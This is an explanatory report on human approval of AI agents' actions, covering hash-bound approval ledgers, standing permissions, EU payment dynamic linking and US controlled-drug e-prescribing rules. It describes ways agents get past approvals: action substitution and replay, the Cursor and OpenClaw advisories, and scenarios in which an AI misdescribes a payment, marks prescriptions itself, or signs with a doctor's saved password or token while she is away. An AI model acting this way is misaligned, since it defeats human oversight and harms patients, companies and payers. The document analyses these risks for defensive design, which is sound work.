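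Confinement also moves trust to whichever program holds the credential. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends one arrangement in which the reviewer clicks in an approval app and the app reports the approval with its own credentials. A faulty app could report an approval that nobody gave. The design in Pollishetty and Cargill's *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) depends less on the app, because the approver's phone signs the hash of the action. A gateway that the agent cannot reach renders the preview and carries out only the action it has stored. In 27,108 scripted trials, the design stopped attempts to substitute a different action, replay an approval or stretch it beyond its scope. These attacks always succeeded when the approval was not tied to the action. However, the scripts covered only attacks that their writers had thought of,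 and an agent that finds a forgotten token may try something else.

### Four conditions at the commit

Suppose a company's AI system drafts a payment of $4,800 to the parts supplier. Clerks may approve up to $5,000, and anything larger needs the finance manager. The clerk approves the payment, and the approval ledger gains an entry roughly like this one, in which all the values are invented:

```
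entry       8812
decision    approve
reviewer    clerk-22, may approve up to $5,000
change      hash 3fa0…81c4
evidence    hash of the invoice and checks on her screen
policy      version 14
ledger      as it stood at entry 8790
path        fetch invoice → run checks → clerk approves
```

The commit program pays only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the software actually took include the approval that this payment requires.
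2. The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed when the task began.
3. The payment about to go out has the hash in the entry.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, that source is valid for this payment.

The first condition needs a plan, which is a map of the possible steps and the routes between them. Before the task runs, a validator checks that no route reaches the payment without passing a suitable approval. At the commit, the program compares the route taken with the plan. A clerk's approval on the route for small payments doesn't count if the software took the route for large ones. The record of the route comes from the system that runs the steps, never from the AI. The design allows for one decision-maker at each approval. A company that wants two signatures on a large payment would have to extend it, which Bindschaedler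 and colleagues list as an open problem.

The second condition keeps the clerk's decision under one set of rules throughout a task and lets an auditor later reconstruct which rules applied. But it keeps only the approval ledger fixed, not the supplier's entry in the accounts. If somebody changes the supplier's bank details between the preview and the commit, all four conditions may still hold, so the company also needs a version check on the supplier's record.

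Fixing the policy also has a drawback. If the company lowers the clerk's limit to $3,000 while she is reading, the design appears to judge her approval by the limit in force when the task began. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead requires the permission to be valid at the moment of the write. One of the published security advisories in that paper concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent product that carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. The stricter approach seems better for payments and prescriptions, since a company that withdraws a permission presumably wants it to stop working. A system could record the old policy for the auditor and still check the new one before it pays.

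*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the same worry to evidence. For example, an AI agent might order parts based on a supplier's certificate that the issuer revokes while the agent is working. A hash check would miss the revocation because the file itself has not changed. In the strict version of the paper's design, every input the agent relied on must stay valid until the write is complete. The prototype stopped all the faults the researchers planted and added about three milliseconds to each write.

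The third condition is the hash comparison from the approval token, which products often get wrong. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but ran it with arguments that the display had hidden. In the other five, the approval still counted after something had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

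A change to bank details based on a forged letter can satisfy all four conditions. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the contract establishes only that a valid decision based on recorded evidence covers the action, not that the decision was correct, whether it came from a reviewer, a policy or an automatic rule.

### Approving with edits

Reviewers often want most of a draft but not all of it. If the AI proposes raising the lisinopril dose to 20 mg and the doctor prefers 15 mg, a log that shows only her approval of 15 mg hides what the AI proposed. A log that shows the AI's draft beside the word "approved" is simply false. The guarded commit therefore records three things, here with invented hashes:

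```
before   10 mg → 20 mg   hash 9c41…e07b   the AI's draft
change   20 mg → 15 mg   hash 52be…a913   the doctor's edit
after    10 mg → 15 mg   hash d07a…46f8   the version to write
```

"Before" here means the AI's draft, not the old value in the chart. A program applies the edit to the draft, confirms that the result matches the third version, and only then adds the entry to the ledger. The commit program accepts only that third version.

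The doctor should see the finished version before she approves it. This matters in a chart note, where she might correct the dose in one line but leave "continue 20 mg" three paragraphs below. It hardly matters when she is editing only a single dose.

Saved edits are also useful for checking later drafts. If translators keep correcting the same term, for example, the system can check for it automatically. But the edits include only the mistakes that reviewers noticed, so a wrong line that everyone accepted won't appear among them.

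### Tests on past decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt the design's records from 271,035 public traces of decisions people had already made, rather than installing the design anywhere. The traces cover AI-written code that programmers reviewed, machine translations that Wikipedia editors corrected, and suggestions from a writing assistant, but none came from finance or medicine.

In one test, the researchers generated 999 artificial plans and planted faults in them: a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval, or an approval that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which shows that the route-checking algorithm works on faults of those kinds. In another test, they recomputed the hashes of the stored documents, and all 252,386 matched. This shows that the system can retrieve the document a reviewer dealt with,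 but not that the reviewer's screen displayed it properly.

A third test measured how many reviews the system could skip, and how often the person's decision had differed from the one the system would have used instead. In the first setting, the system reused an earlier decision when the same case came up again. In the second, it also applied automatic rules.

| | Code review | Translation | Writing assistance |
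|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all traces | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all traces | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreement among the skipped reviews, with rules | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

(The writing assistant had no automatic rule, so its figures don't change.)

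The last row matters most to anyone considering skipping reviews. In code review, the rule let through changes that touched only documentation, which people had nearly always approved. The translation rule let through short passages from low-risk subjects if they passed checks on terminology and structure. It skipped another 8.21% of reviews and added disagreement on 5.20% of all traces, so the translator had done something different in about 63% of the cases it let through (5.20 ÷ 8.21). The researchers call the rule unsafe as a general bypass.

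Recognisable patterns accounted for 13.8% of the disagreements in the combined setting. In most of these, the translators had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the rule's checks could not detect. The other 86% remain unexplained. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, because swapping one acceptable word for another counts the same as correcting a false statement.

The ledger showed which rule had caused the extra disagreement, which is useful to a company that runs dozens of rules. The researchers did not show that an ordinary approval system would have missed it, because they did not compare the design with any system in use. They also did not test whether an agent in a real deployment could get around the commit program. The guarantee depends more on that than on anything they measured.

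### Reusing an earlier approval

The guarded commit reuses an earlier decision only after three checks. The policy version must be the same, the new case must match the old one when both are put in a standard form, and the earlier reviewer's authority must still be valid. An approval from a doctor whose prescribing rights the hospital has since withdrawn would fail the third check. If all three checks pass, the system adds a new ledger entry that points back to the original decision. The system can't use that new entry as the source for another reuse.

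The second check determines how much work reuse saves and how risky it is. For code, the repository, the exact changes and the test results must match, and reuse skipped under 1% of reviews. For translation, the original passage, the two languages and the policy must match, but the rest of the article can differ. Even without the automatic rule, the translators had disagreed with the reused decision in roughly a third of the cases it covered (5.35 ÷ 16.79).

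A hospital would probably be closer to the first situation. If the match for a lisinopril order includes the patient's latest creatinine, potassium and blood pressure, two cases will almost never be the same, and the doctor saves no work. If it includes only the drug and the change of dose, an approval given for one patient could authorise another patient's prescription.

A duplicate invoice is by definition the same as one that the clerk has already approved. Unless the system also checks whether the company has paid the first invoice, it will match the duplicate to the earlier approval and pay twice, and the ledger will hold a valid entry for each payment.

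If the clerk pressed "Approve" without reading the first invoice, reuse also applies that unread approval to every later match. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents to do, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that this matters for tools that predict future permissions from past ones. Even if the clerk read the first invoice closely, she has never seen the second. The new entry is therefore good evidence that the case met the company's test for reuse, but not that she approved that payment.

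### Standing permissions

A *standing permission* is one that a person gives before the change exists. Examples include "always allow" buttons and rules such as "pay this landlord up to $2,000 a month". Approving a batch of payments is different, because the clerk can already see every payment in the batch. On Liu and Liu's scale, an action under a standing permission is at A3 (bounded delegated action), not A2.

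The appeal of automatic approval is fewer interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding assistant showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved actions inside a sandbox. A correctly configured sandbox limits what can go wrong, but "always allow" has no such limit. The same paper criticizes "always allow" for quietly widening what the user trusts.

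People sometimes choose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, not because they trust the system. Of the 16 participants in a study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 had used it for this reason, and only three read prompts carefully. When the researchers limited each permission to a specific boundary, participants chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often. The researchers count this as a gain in security because each permission covered much less. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the scope of a permission matters more than how many permissions someone gives.

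Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission rules that users set themselves. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or block each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but after counting the time spent setting them, Yan found no reliable time saving. The group with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions.

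Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the rules let only 15 run automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. It isn't clear why people with rules approved more at the prompts. Part of the difference may come from who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" got no prompt for that kind of action. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison, and no real money was at stake.

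AWS advises customers to tie each standing permission to a specific command, pattern of values or resource, and to keep every permission open to audit and withdrawal. Customers should also exclude high-risk actions or have someone reconfirm them at set intervals. AWS says the human judgment moves to the moment when the person grants the permission. The record of a later payment should therefore name the rule, its author and its date, and shouldn't say that the author approved the payment. Santos-Grueiro adds that before each action, the system must establish from the recorded scope that the permission covers that exact action, with all its inputs. A rule that allows "updates to supplier records" without listing the fields would let the AI replace a bank account number as well as correct a postcode.

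## European payment rules: a code tied to the amount and the payee

Anyone in the European Union who sends money through a bank's website or app already gives something close to an approval token. The bank asks for a code or a fingerprint, and the approval works only for one amount and one payee. *Dynamic linking*, as this is legally known, has been compulsory since 2019, so it is probably the most widely used approval that covers specific fields of a transaction.

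The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), requires banks and other payment providers to apply *strong customer authentication* when someone pays online. This means checking at least two different kinds of proof, such as a PIN the payer knows and a phone the payer has. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details. According to its preamble, payments made at a distance carry a higher risk of fraud, so the authentication must also tie each one to an amount and a payee.

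### What the code covers

Article 5 of that regulation, *Dynamic linking*, has four main requirements:

- (a) The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- (b) The code is specific to the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to.
- (c) The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- (d) Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

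The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information it displays from disclosure, forgery and alteration throughout the process. It can choose the technology. The preamble, in EU Monitor's copy, mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs.

Suppose a Dutch company's AI system drafts a payment of €4,800 to the parts supplier. The clerk's phone shows her the amount and the supplier's IBAN (international bank account number), and she approves. The phone and the bank share a secret key, k, from which the phone computes a six-digit code. The code and the accounts here are invented:

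```
code = f(k; €4,800.00, NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00) = 602 918
```

Before it pays, the bank repeats the calculation on the payment it is about to make and compares the result with the clerk's code.

| Change after the clerk approves | Amount | Account ending | Code the bank computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,800 | 4300 | 602 918 | Bank pays |
| Different account | €4,800 | 1746 | 177 340 | Bank refuses |
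| Different amount | €8,400 | 4300 | 945 072 | Bank refuses |
| Different reference text | €4,800 | 4300 | 602 918 | Bank pays |

A six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of also being valid for an altered payment. That is low enough if the bank stops accepting attempts after a few wrong codes.

The altered reference gets through because Article 5 doesn't require the code to cover it. If the reference changes from invoice 2207 to invoice 2270, the supplier's software credits invoice 2270 and sends a reminder for 2207, which the company may then pay again. An altered reference can do much more harm when the payee is a broker that collects all its customers' money in one bank account and uses the reference to decide whose balance to credit. If the company sends €4,800 to such a broker, a thief who is also a customer there can alter the reference and have the money credited to himself,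 without changing the amount or the payee that the clerk approved.

Article 5 sets only a minimum, so a bank could also include the payment's reference, purpose, date and a state version in the code, though the article mentions none of these. Without a state version, the clerk's code remains valid if the supplier cancels the invoice after she approves the payment, because the amount and the payee haven't changed.

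The EU is about to replace most of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives some protection to payment details that the code doesn't cover. It forbids payment initiation services (firms that place orders with a customer's bank for her) from changing the amount, the payee "or any other feature of the transaction". It also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party modified it without the customer's consent, apparently whichever field was changed. The company might therefore have a claim over the altered reference, even though the code matched throughout.

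### How much of the account number

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, publishes answers to questions about these rules. One questioner asked whether a code could cover only the digits of an IBAN, since IBANs also contain letters and some of the small devices banks give customers for generating codes have only number keys.

For the supplier's IBAN, that would mean leaving out "NL" and "ABNA", which loses little information. An account at another Dutch bank could have the same ten-digit number, but the two check digits after "NL" also depend on the bank, so they would match in only about one in a hundred such cases.

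The EBA's answer, in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, went much further than the question. It allows the code to include a meaningful part of the IBAN "or none at all", provided that the provider meets the four requirements. The EBA did not define a meaningful part. If a code covered only the last four digits of the account and the bank checked nothing else, about one account in 10,000 could replace the supplier's without changing the code. That would seem to break requirement (d), so the limit on how much of the IBAN a provider can leave out comes mostly from the four requirements.

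A code can be specific to an amount and a payee without containing either. The bank can generate a random number, store it in a database with the amount and the payee, and cancel the number if either changes.

An industry group for mobile payments asked the EBA where the code must be created, because a phone may not yet have the amount and payee when the customer authenticates. The EBA answered in *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking* that the provider doesn't have to compute the code on the customer's device. It can generate the code and link it to the payment at any stage before the customer's final authorisation.

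These answers give banks a lot of freedom, and the payment can be just as safe from alteration, but the code is weaker evidence afterwards. If the code is a random number, an outside expert can't recalculate it and must rely on the bank's database. Even with the shared key in the example, the bank could have produced the code itself. A digital signature from a key that never leaves the clerk's phone is better evidence because the bank can check the signature but can't create it.

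### A correct code over a false display

In the cases so far, the clerk's screen was correct and the payment changed afterwards. Suppose instead that malware on her computer changes the payment as she submits it. She enters the account ending 4300, the malware sends the bank an order for the account ending 1746, and her browser still shows 4300. The bank then asks her, on her phone, to approve a payment to 1746.

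If the phone displays the account from the bank's order, she can notice that it isn't the one she meant to pay. If the phone shows only "Approve €4,800?", she has no account number to check. If the attacker also controls the phone's screen, the screen shows account 4300, she approves, and the phone computes a correct code for account 1746. The bank recomputes the code, finds a match and pays the thief.

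The missing property is display integrity, which the approval token also depended on. Security engineers call it "what you see is what you sign". Under requirement (b), the code must be specific to the payee "agreed to by the payer", so a code for 1746 breaks the rule. But the bank's software can compare the code only with the order it received, not with what the clerk thought she was approving, and the log looks like that of an honest payment. If the display was false, a correct code proves that someone used the clerk's key for a payment to 1746, but very little about whom she meant to pay.

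This is why the duty to protect the displayed information matters as much as the mathematics behind the code. The EBA repeated that duty when it allowed banks to compute the code elsewhere, and noted that the duty covers the generation, transmission and use of the code. A separate device with its own screen helps because an attacker then has to control two devices. A customer who banks and approves on the same phone loses some of that protection.

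An AI system can cause a similar problem without any malware. Suppose it writes the approval request and describes the payment as "Monthly invoice, usual supplier", when the account number came from a forged letter. The clerk then approves the AI's description of the payment. Like the approval token, the display should come from the order itself, and it should include the account number even if the AI's description omits it.

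Even with an accurate account number, the clerk can't tell who owns the account. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that providers in the euro area have had to offer a name check on euro transfers since October 2025, and that the new regulation will extend it to all credit transfers. The bank compares the payee's name on the order with the name on the account. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the provider must refuse the order if the name and the account don't match. The Council's April text instead applies the existing rules for euro transfers, under which the provider warns the customer of a mismatch but the customer can still go ahead.

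The name check would catch many forged bank letters if the name on the order came from somewhere other than the letter. If the AI system copies the new account number and account holder's name from the letter into the supplier's entry, the bank will compare the forger's name with the forger's account and report a match. The company should keep the supplier's old name in the order, or at least require a separate approval to change it.

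### Batches

Companies often pay hundreds of suppliers and employees with one approval. Article 5 allows this if the code is specific to the total amount and the specified payees. In the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, someone asked whether the payer must be made aware of every payee, which would be impractical in a large batch.

Under the EBA's answer, the provider must link the code to every payee in the batch, so replacing one account out of 400 invalidates the approval. The payer must be able to check the list but does not have to. A bank can apparently show "400 payments, €1,120,000" with a link to the list and accept the payer's approval even if she never opens it.

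There is also a gap in what the code must cover. Read literally, the batch rule doesn't tie the code to each payment's amount:

```
            supplier A    supplier B    total
approved    €9,000        €1,000        €10,000
altered     €1,000        €9,000        €10,000
```

The payees and the total are the same in both rows, so a code tied only to them would also be valid for the altered batch. Supplier B, or someone who controls its account, gains €8,000. Under requirement (d), any change to "the amount" voids the code. This may cover the individual payments as well, but the more specific rule for batches mentions only the total. A bank can avoid the problem by computing the code from a hash of the whole payment file.

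The EBA's concession about the list is reasonable. Few people can compare 400 account numbers with their suppliers' real ones every month, and forcing the clerk to scroll to the end would mostly teach her to scroll without checking. But the concession means that "made aware" here requires only that the payer could have read the preview. Even for a single payment, Article 5 requires the provider to show the amount and the payee, but not to check whether the payer looked at them.

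Opening the list doesn't help much either if the clerk checks entries at random. If an AI system has copied one forged account number into a batch of 400 entries and she checks 20, she has a 5% chance of reaching the forged one. Software can improve those odds by showing her which accounts are new since the last batch. If there are only two, she can telephone both suppliers.

### Authentication and authorisation

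Suppose a private customer complains that €4,800 has gone from her account to someone she has never heard of, and the bank finds a correct code in its log. Article 72 of PSD2, *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2015), limits what the bank can conclude from the code.

The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical fault affected it. But its record that someone used a payment instrument "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment instrument can be a card or an agreed procedure, such as approving payments in the bank's app. The bank must provide supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence.

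*Authentication* is a check of someone's credentials, while *authorisation* is the customer's consent to the payment. Under Article 72, the bank can't treat a correct code as automatic proof of consent. The word "necessarily" still leaves room for a court to find the record convincing alongside other facts, such as earlier payments to the same person.

The new regulation strengthens this rule in Article 55 of the April text:

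| | PSD2, Article 72 | New regulation, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must prove about the payment | Authentication, accurate recording, entry in the accounts, no technical fault | Authorisation, accurate recording, entry in the accounts, no technical fault |
| What may not be enough to prove authorisation | The recorded use of a payment instrument | Authentication, including strong customer authentication, even with accurate records and no technical fault |
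| The customer's own account of events | No specific rule | The provider must ask for it and consider it, and can't treat silence alone as proof against her |

The change from "authentication" to "authorisation" in the first row seems significant, because the bank then has to prove that the customer consented as well as that its own system worked. The rule about the customer's account also brings in facts that no code can contain, such as a phone call just before the payment.

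A payer can authorise a payment without making an informed decision. When the clerk pays the forger because of the bank letter, her company has consented to a payment to that account, so the payment is probably authorised even though it rests on a lie. The new regulation gives some victims in this position a refund, and calls their payments "fraudulent authorised" ones. The refund is only for consumers, and only when the fraudster posed as the consumer's own payment provider through that provider's channels. According to The Paypers, it does not cover investment scams, romance scams or fraudsters posing as police officers. A company deceived by a false supplier doesn't qualify either, because it isn't a consumer and the fraudster didn't pose as its bank.

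The new regulation does not apply yet. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee then approved the regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is due to vote around 14 December. Changing or rejecting the text at that stage would take a majority of all members, not just of those voting. Article numbers have already changed since April. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so The Paypers expects it to start applying between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, PSD2 and the Commission's 2018 regulation govern these payments. The EBA doesn't systematically review its old answers when the law changes, so its answers on IBANs and batches may need to be rechecked.

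### When an AI agent pays and the person is away

Dynamic linking works best when the amount and payee are already settled and someone is there to approve the payment. When an AI agent shops for someone, that person may be absent and the amount and payee may still be undecided. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of message formats for such purchases, with support from companies including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. It relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised.

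If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. The cart mandate is close to an approval token, with the cart as its field set. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance that describes what she wants and sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can complete the purchase once it finds something that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part, and whether the user was present.

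OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. In its original form, the buyer confirmed the order in the chat, and the agent passed the shop a payment token limited to that shop and a maximum amount. The limits protected the buyer if someone stole the token, but they did not replace her approval of the purchase.

An intent mandate is a signed standing permission. Suppose the company signs one for "good brake pads for our vans, up to €600, by Friday", and on Thursday the agent buys a set for €580 from a shop the clerk has never heard of. The signature proves that the company agreed to those words and limits. A program can check the price and the date, but deciding whether the brake pads are good takes judgment, and here the agent decided. As with other standing permissions, the log should name the mandate rather than record the €580 payment as "approved by clerk".

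European law does not clearly provide for the second kind of purchase. Article 85 of the April text keeps dynamic linking for remote payment orders, which ties the code to a specific amount and payee, but neither exists on Monday. The present rules already allow some uncertainty about the amount. When a hotel blocks €150 on a guest's card before the final bill, the code is tied to the €150 she agreed to block, but she knows which hotel she is dealing with.

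The new regulation has two main routes for payments without the payer's involvement, and both also start from a known payee:

- Payments that the payee initiates, such as a subscription charge, don't need strong customer authentication if the payer takes no part in them. If she gives the payee the mandate online with her payment provider's involvement, setting it up does need it.
- Recurring credit transfers that the payee requests can go through without a new authentication if an agreement between the two sets out how often and how much. Where the amounts can vary, the agreement must say when. Setting it up needs strong customer authentication.

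An AI agent that reorders brake pads from the company's usual supplier could probably use one of these. An agent that searches all shops for the best offer probably could not, because the company hasn't given the chosen shop a mandate. Someone would then have to come back to approve the final amount and payee, or the bank would need an exemption. The EBA will design the exemptions based on factors such as the risk of fraud, the amount and whether the payment recurs.

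Articles 85 and 85a, which contain these routes, don't mention AI agents, and whether the bank should ask for a code may depend on who sends the payment order. If the shop charges a card for brake pads under an earlier mandate, the payee initiates the payment. If the agent buys the same brake pads by filling in the checkout page as the clerk would have done, the company appears to be placing the payment order, and the bank should ask for a code.

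Giving the agent the clerk's banking password or approval device is a poor way to avoid the question in practice. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and under the new regulation a customer who fails to do so through gross negligence bears all the losses from unauthorised payments. Sharing the credentials would also destroy the evidence of who approved a payment, because the bank could no longer tell the clerk's approvals from the agent's.

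Spending limits are a better safeguard. Under the April text, customers can set a maximum for each transaction or period, and the bank must refuse any order that exceeds it. An increase made online requires strong customer authentication and takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has opted out of the delay. Opting out is also subject to the delay, so an agent that a fraudster has manipulated can't remove the limit and immediately empty the account.

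The customer can also withdraw her consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. A signature doesn't show whether consent has been withdrawn, so if the company cancels the brake-pad mandate on Wednesday, the agent's copy will still pass a signature check on Thursday. The shop or the bank therefore has to check that the mandate is still in force immediately before taking the money.

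## United States rules for signing prescriptions and medical records

The US rules on prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs (those with a risk of misuse or dependence) cover nearly the whole prescription, whereas a European payment code has to cover only an amount and a payee. The US rules also govern what the prescriber sees and does just before signing. They would not apply to the lisinopril order, because lisinopril is not a controlled drug.

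The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued these rules in 2010 as Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, from the government's continuously updated online edition, gives the text as of 7 August 2026. A prescription is not valid if the prescribing software doesn't meet the requirements or if a required function is switched off when the doctor signs.

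### From an AI draft to a signed prescription

A surgeon is about to send a patient home after a knee operation. An AI system that listened to their conversation drafts a prescription for 20 tablets of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Each tablet is 5 mg, and the patient may take one every six hours for pain. Part 1311 sets out what happens next:

1. The doctor or her agent enters the prescription, but only the doctor may sign it.
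2. The software displays the prescription in a list that covers a single patient.
3. The doctor marks each prescription that is ready for signing.
4. While the prescription is still on the screen, the software prompts her for *two-factor authentication*. Like a European payer, she must supply two different kinds of proof, which here can be a password, a separate device such as a smartcard, or a fingerprint.
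5. Completing the two factors counts as her legal signature. The software stamps the time, digitally signs the required contents and archives the signed copy.
6. The software sends the prescription to the pharmacy as soon as possible. It must not send one that nobody has signed this way.

The word "agent" in the first step predates AI drafting. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), which explains the rule and answers public comments on it, discusses nurses and office staff. A hospital could treat the AI as the surgeon's agent or as part of her software. The choice makes little difference to her, because she has the same responsibility for an electronic prescription as for one she writes on paper. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* adds that this applies whether she or her staff entered the information.

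Prescribing software may treat a user as a prescriber only if it can link that user to a DEA registration number, so an AI system can't get its own permission to sign. It could sign only by using a doctor's credential. Granting signing permission takes two people, which applies the maker-checker rule to access instead of to individual prescriptions.

The preview and the digital signature cover slightly different things. The table gives the minimum for each, and software companies can add to both.

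| Item | On the signing screen | Under the digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Date of issue | Yes | Yes |
| Patient's name | Yes | Yes |
| Patient's address | No | Yes |
| Drug, strength, form, quantity and directions | Yes | Yes |
| Refills or earliest fill date, if any | Yes | Yes |
| Prescriber's name, address and DEA number | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacy | No | No |
| Allergies and other medicines | No | No |

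DEA first proposed to show the patient's address as well. Two software companies objected that most doctors wouldn't recognise a wrong address, since they usually identify patients by name and date of birth. DEA dropped the address from the screen but didn't add the date of birth. If the hospital has two patients called Maria Garcia, the required part of the screen looks the same for both. The surgeon's signature also covers an address she may never have seen.

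The doctor's signature doesn't cover the pharmacy, because doctors often sign first and leave their staff to add it. If an AI system adds the pharmacy instead, it can send a valid prescription to a branch across the city without affecting the signature.

The read set, in the last row, is the omission that matters most for the patient. If she already takes lorazepam, a sedative, adding oxycodone can slow her breathing dangerously. Many record systems would show a warning, but Part 1311 doesn't require the signing screen to mention the lorazepam.

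### When the prescription changes

Suppose a fault in the AI system turns 20 tablets into 60. What happens next depends on when it does so.

If the quantity changes after the surgeon has marked the prescription as ready, the software must have her review it and mark it again before she can sign. If it changes after she signs, the change cancels the prescription. A change on the way to the pharmacy makes the prescription invalid, even if a computer only cuts off the end of a line, though software may convert the prescription's format so that the pharmacy can read it. But if the AI's original draft had the wrong quantity, 60, the surgeon can mark, sign and send the prescription without breaking any of these rules, and catching the mistake depends on her reading the number.

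A pharmacy's computer won't necessarily refuse a prescription that is legally invalid. The doctor's digital signature usually stays in the archive at the doctor's end, and the prescription travels with a mark, which can be a single character, showing that the doctor signed. The pharmacy, or the last company to relay the prescription, then digitally signs the version it receives. If the quantity changed from 20 to 60 tablets on the way, the pharmacist could dispense 60, and an investigator would find the difference later by comparing the two archived copies. The investigator would have to compare them field by field, because a legitimate format change would also change the hash. A European bank, in contrast, checks the payment code before it pays.

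A stronger method is for the doctor to sign the prescription with her own private key and send the signature with it. The pharmacy must then verify the signature. DEA left this method optional, partly because it didn't expect many practices to adopt it soon.

The signature is useful in a dispute even when it isn't sent with the prescription. DEA reasoned that without it, a doctor could disown a prescription by claiming that somebody altered it in transit. Disproving that claim would take the logs of every company that relayed the prescription, and DEA doesn't require those companies to keep logs.

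The rules also deal with replay, mostly through paperwork, to keep the patient from filling one prescription twice and collecting 40 tablets. If the electronic prescription fails to arrive, the surgeon can print it and sign by hand. The printout must name the original pharmacy and state that the transmission failed. A pharmacist who receives the printout must check whether the electronic version arrived after all, if necessary by asking the original pharmacy. If it did, one of the two must be marked void.

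The DEA rule addresses stale approvals less thoroughly. The DEA had planned to lock doctors out after two minutes of inactivity but dropped the idea when it made the two-factor step itself the signature. The rule sets no time limit between marking a prescription as ready and signing it, and it does not tie the prescription to a particular version of the patient's chart. If a nurse records an allergy to oxycodone in between, the surgeon can still sign, and the required screen will look the same as before.

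### What two factors show about a person

Several technology companies told DEA that two-factor authentication was uncommon, and suggested a clear audit log. DEA replied that a log gives no assurance of who issued a prescription. If somebody else uses the doctor's credential, the log will wrongly show the doctor as the issuer.

Passwords alone are weak in medicine. Staff share computers and can watch each other type, and in a small practice they may be able to guess the doctor's password from personal details such as her pet's name. A physical token helps because the doctor has to hand it over for someone else to use it, and DEA thought she would find that hard to deny. The agency rejected printed cards of codes because a colleague could copy one without the doctor knowing. Fingerprint and iris readers are acceptable if they accept an impostor no more than once in 1,000 attempts. DEA did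 not require the readers to check that the finger or eye belonged to a living person, because no standard for such checks existed.

Two-factor authentication is therefore good evidence that the signer had both factors when signing. Concluding that the signer was the surgeon also requires assuming that she had not shared them.

If a surgeon leaves her smartcard in the reader and tells a nurse the PIN, the nurse can sign for oxycodone and the log will look normal. The rule forbids this, and the DEA can suspend or revoke the surgeon's registration for it, but the software can't detect which of them signed. Every month, the software must give each doctor a list of the controlled drugs prescribed in her name. If she discovers a prescription she didn't sign, she has one business day to report it. However, the rule doesn't include reading the list among her duties, and a doctor who lent out her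 card has a reason not to report what she finds.

An AI agent raises a similar problem even if nobody lends a card. The rule forbids the doctor to let "any other person" use her token or password. It also allows only the registered prescriber to sign and requires her to keep sole possession of the token, so a lawyer who argued that software is not a person would seem to have a poor argument. The technical problem is harder, because an agent that controls the surgeon's signed-in session can do whatever the software lets her do with a mouse and keyboard.

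That includes marking prescriptions as ready. DEA removed a planned authentication step before the list to save doctors time, so marking requires no credential beyond the login. The doctor can then sign every marked prescription for that patient with one use of the two factors. If the AI has drafted three prescriptions and marked them all, the surgeon may touch the fingerprint reader thinking only of the oxycodone and sign for two other drugs too. All three must be on the screen, so she could notice, but the AI has already done the marking, which was supposed to make her consider each one separately.

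Whether the agent can sign alone depends on which authentication factors the surgeon uses. It can't supply her fingerprint, but it may be able to supply her password if it has seen her type it or if the browser has saved it. DEA accepts USB devices as tokens, and the rule requires a token to be separate from the computer but doesn't require anyone to touch it for each signature. If the surgeon leaves in a USB token that responds without a touch, an agent with her password could supply both factors while she is away.

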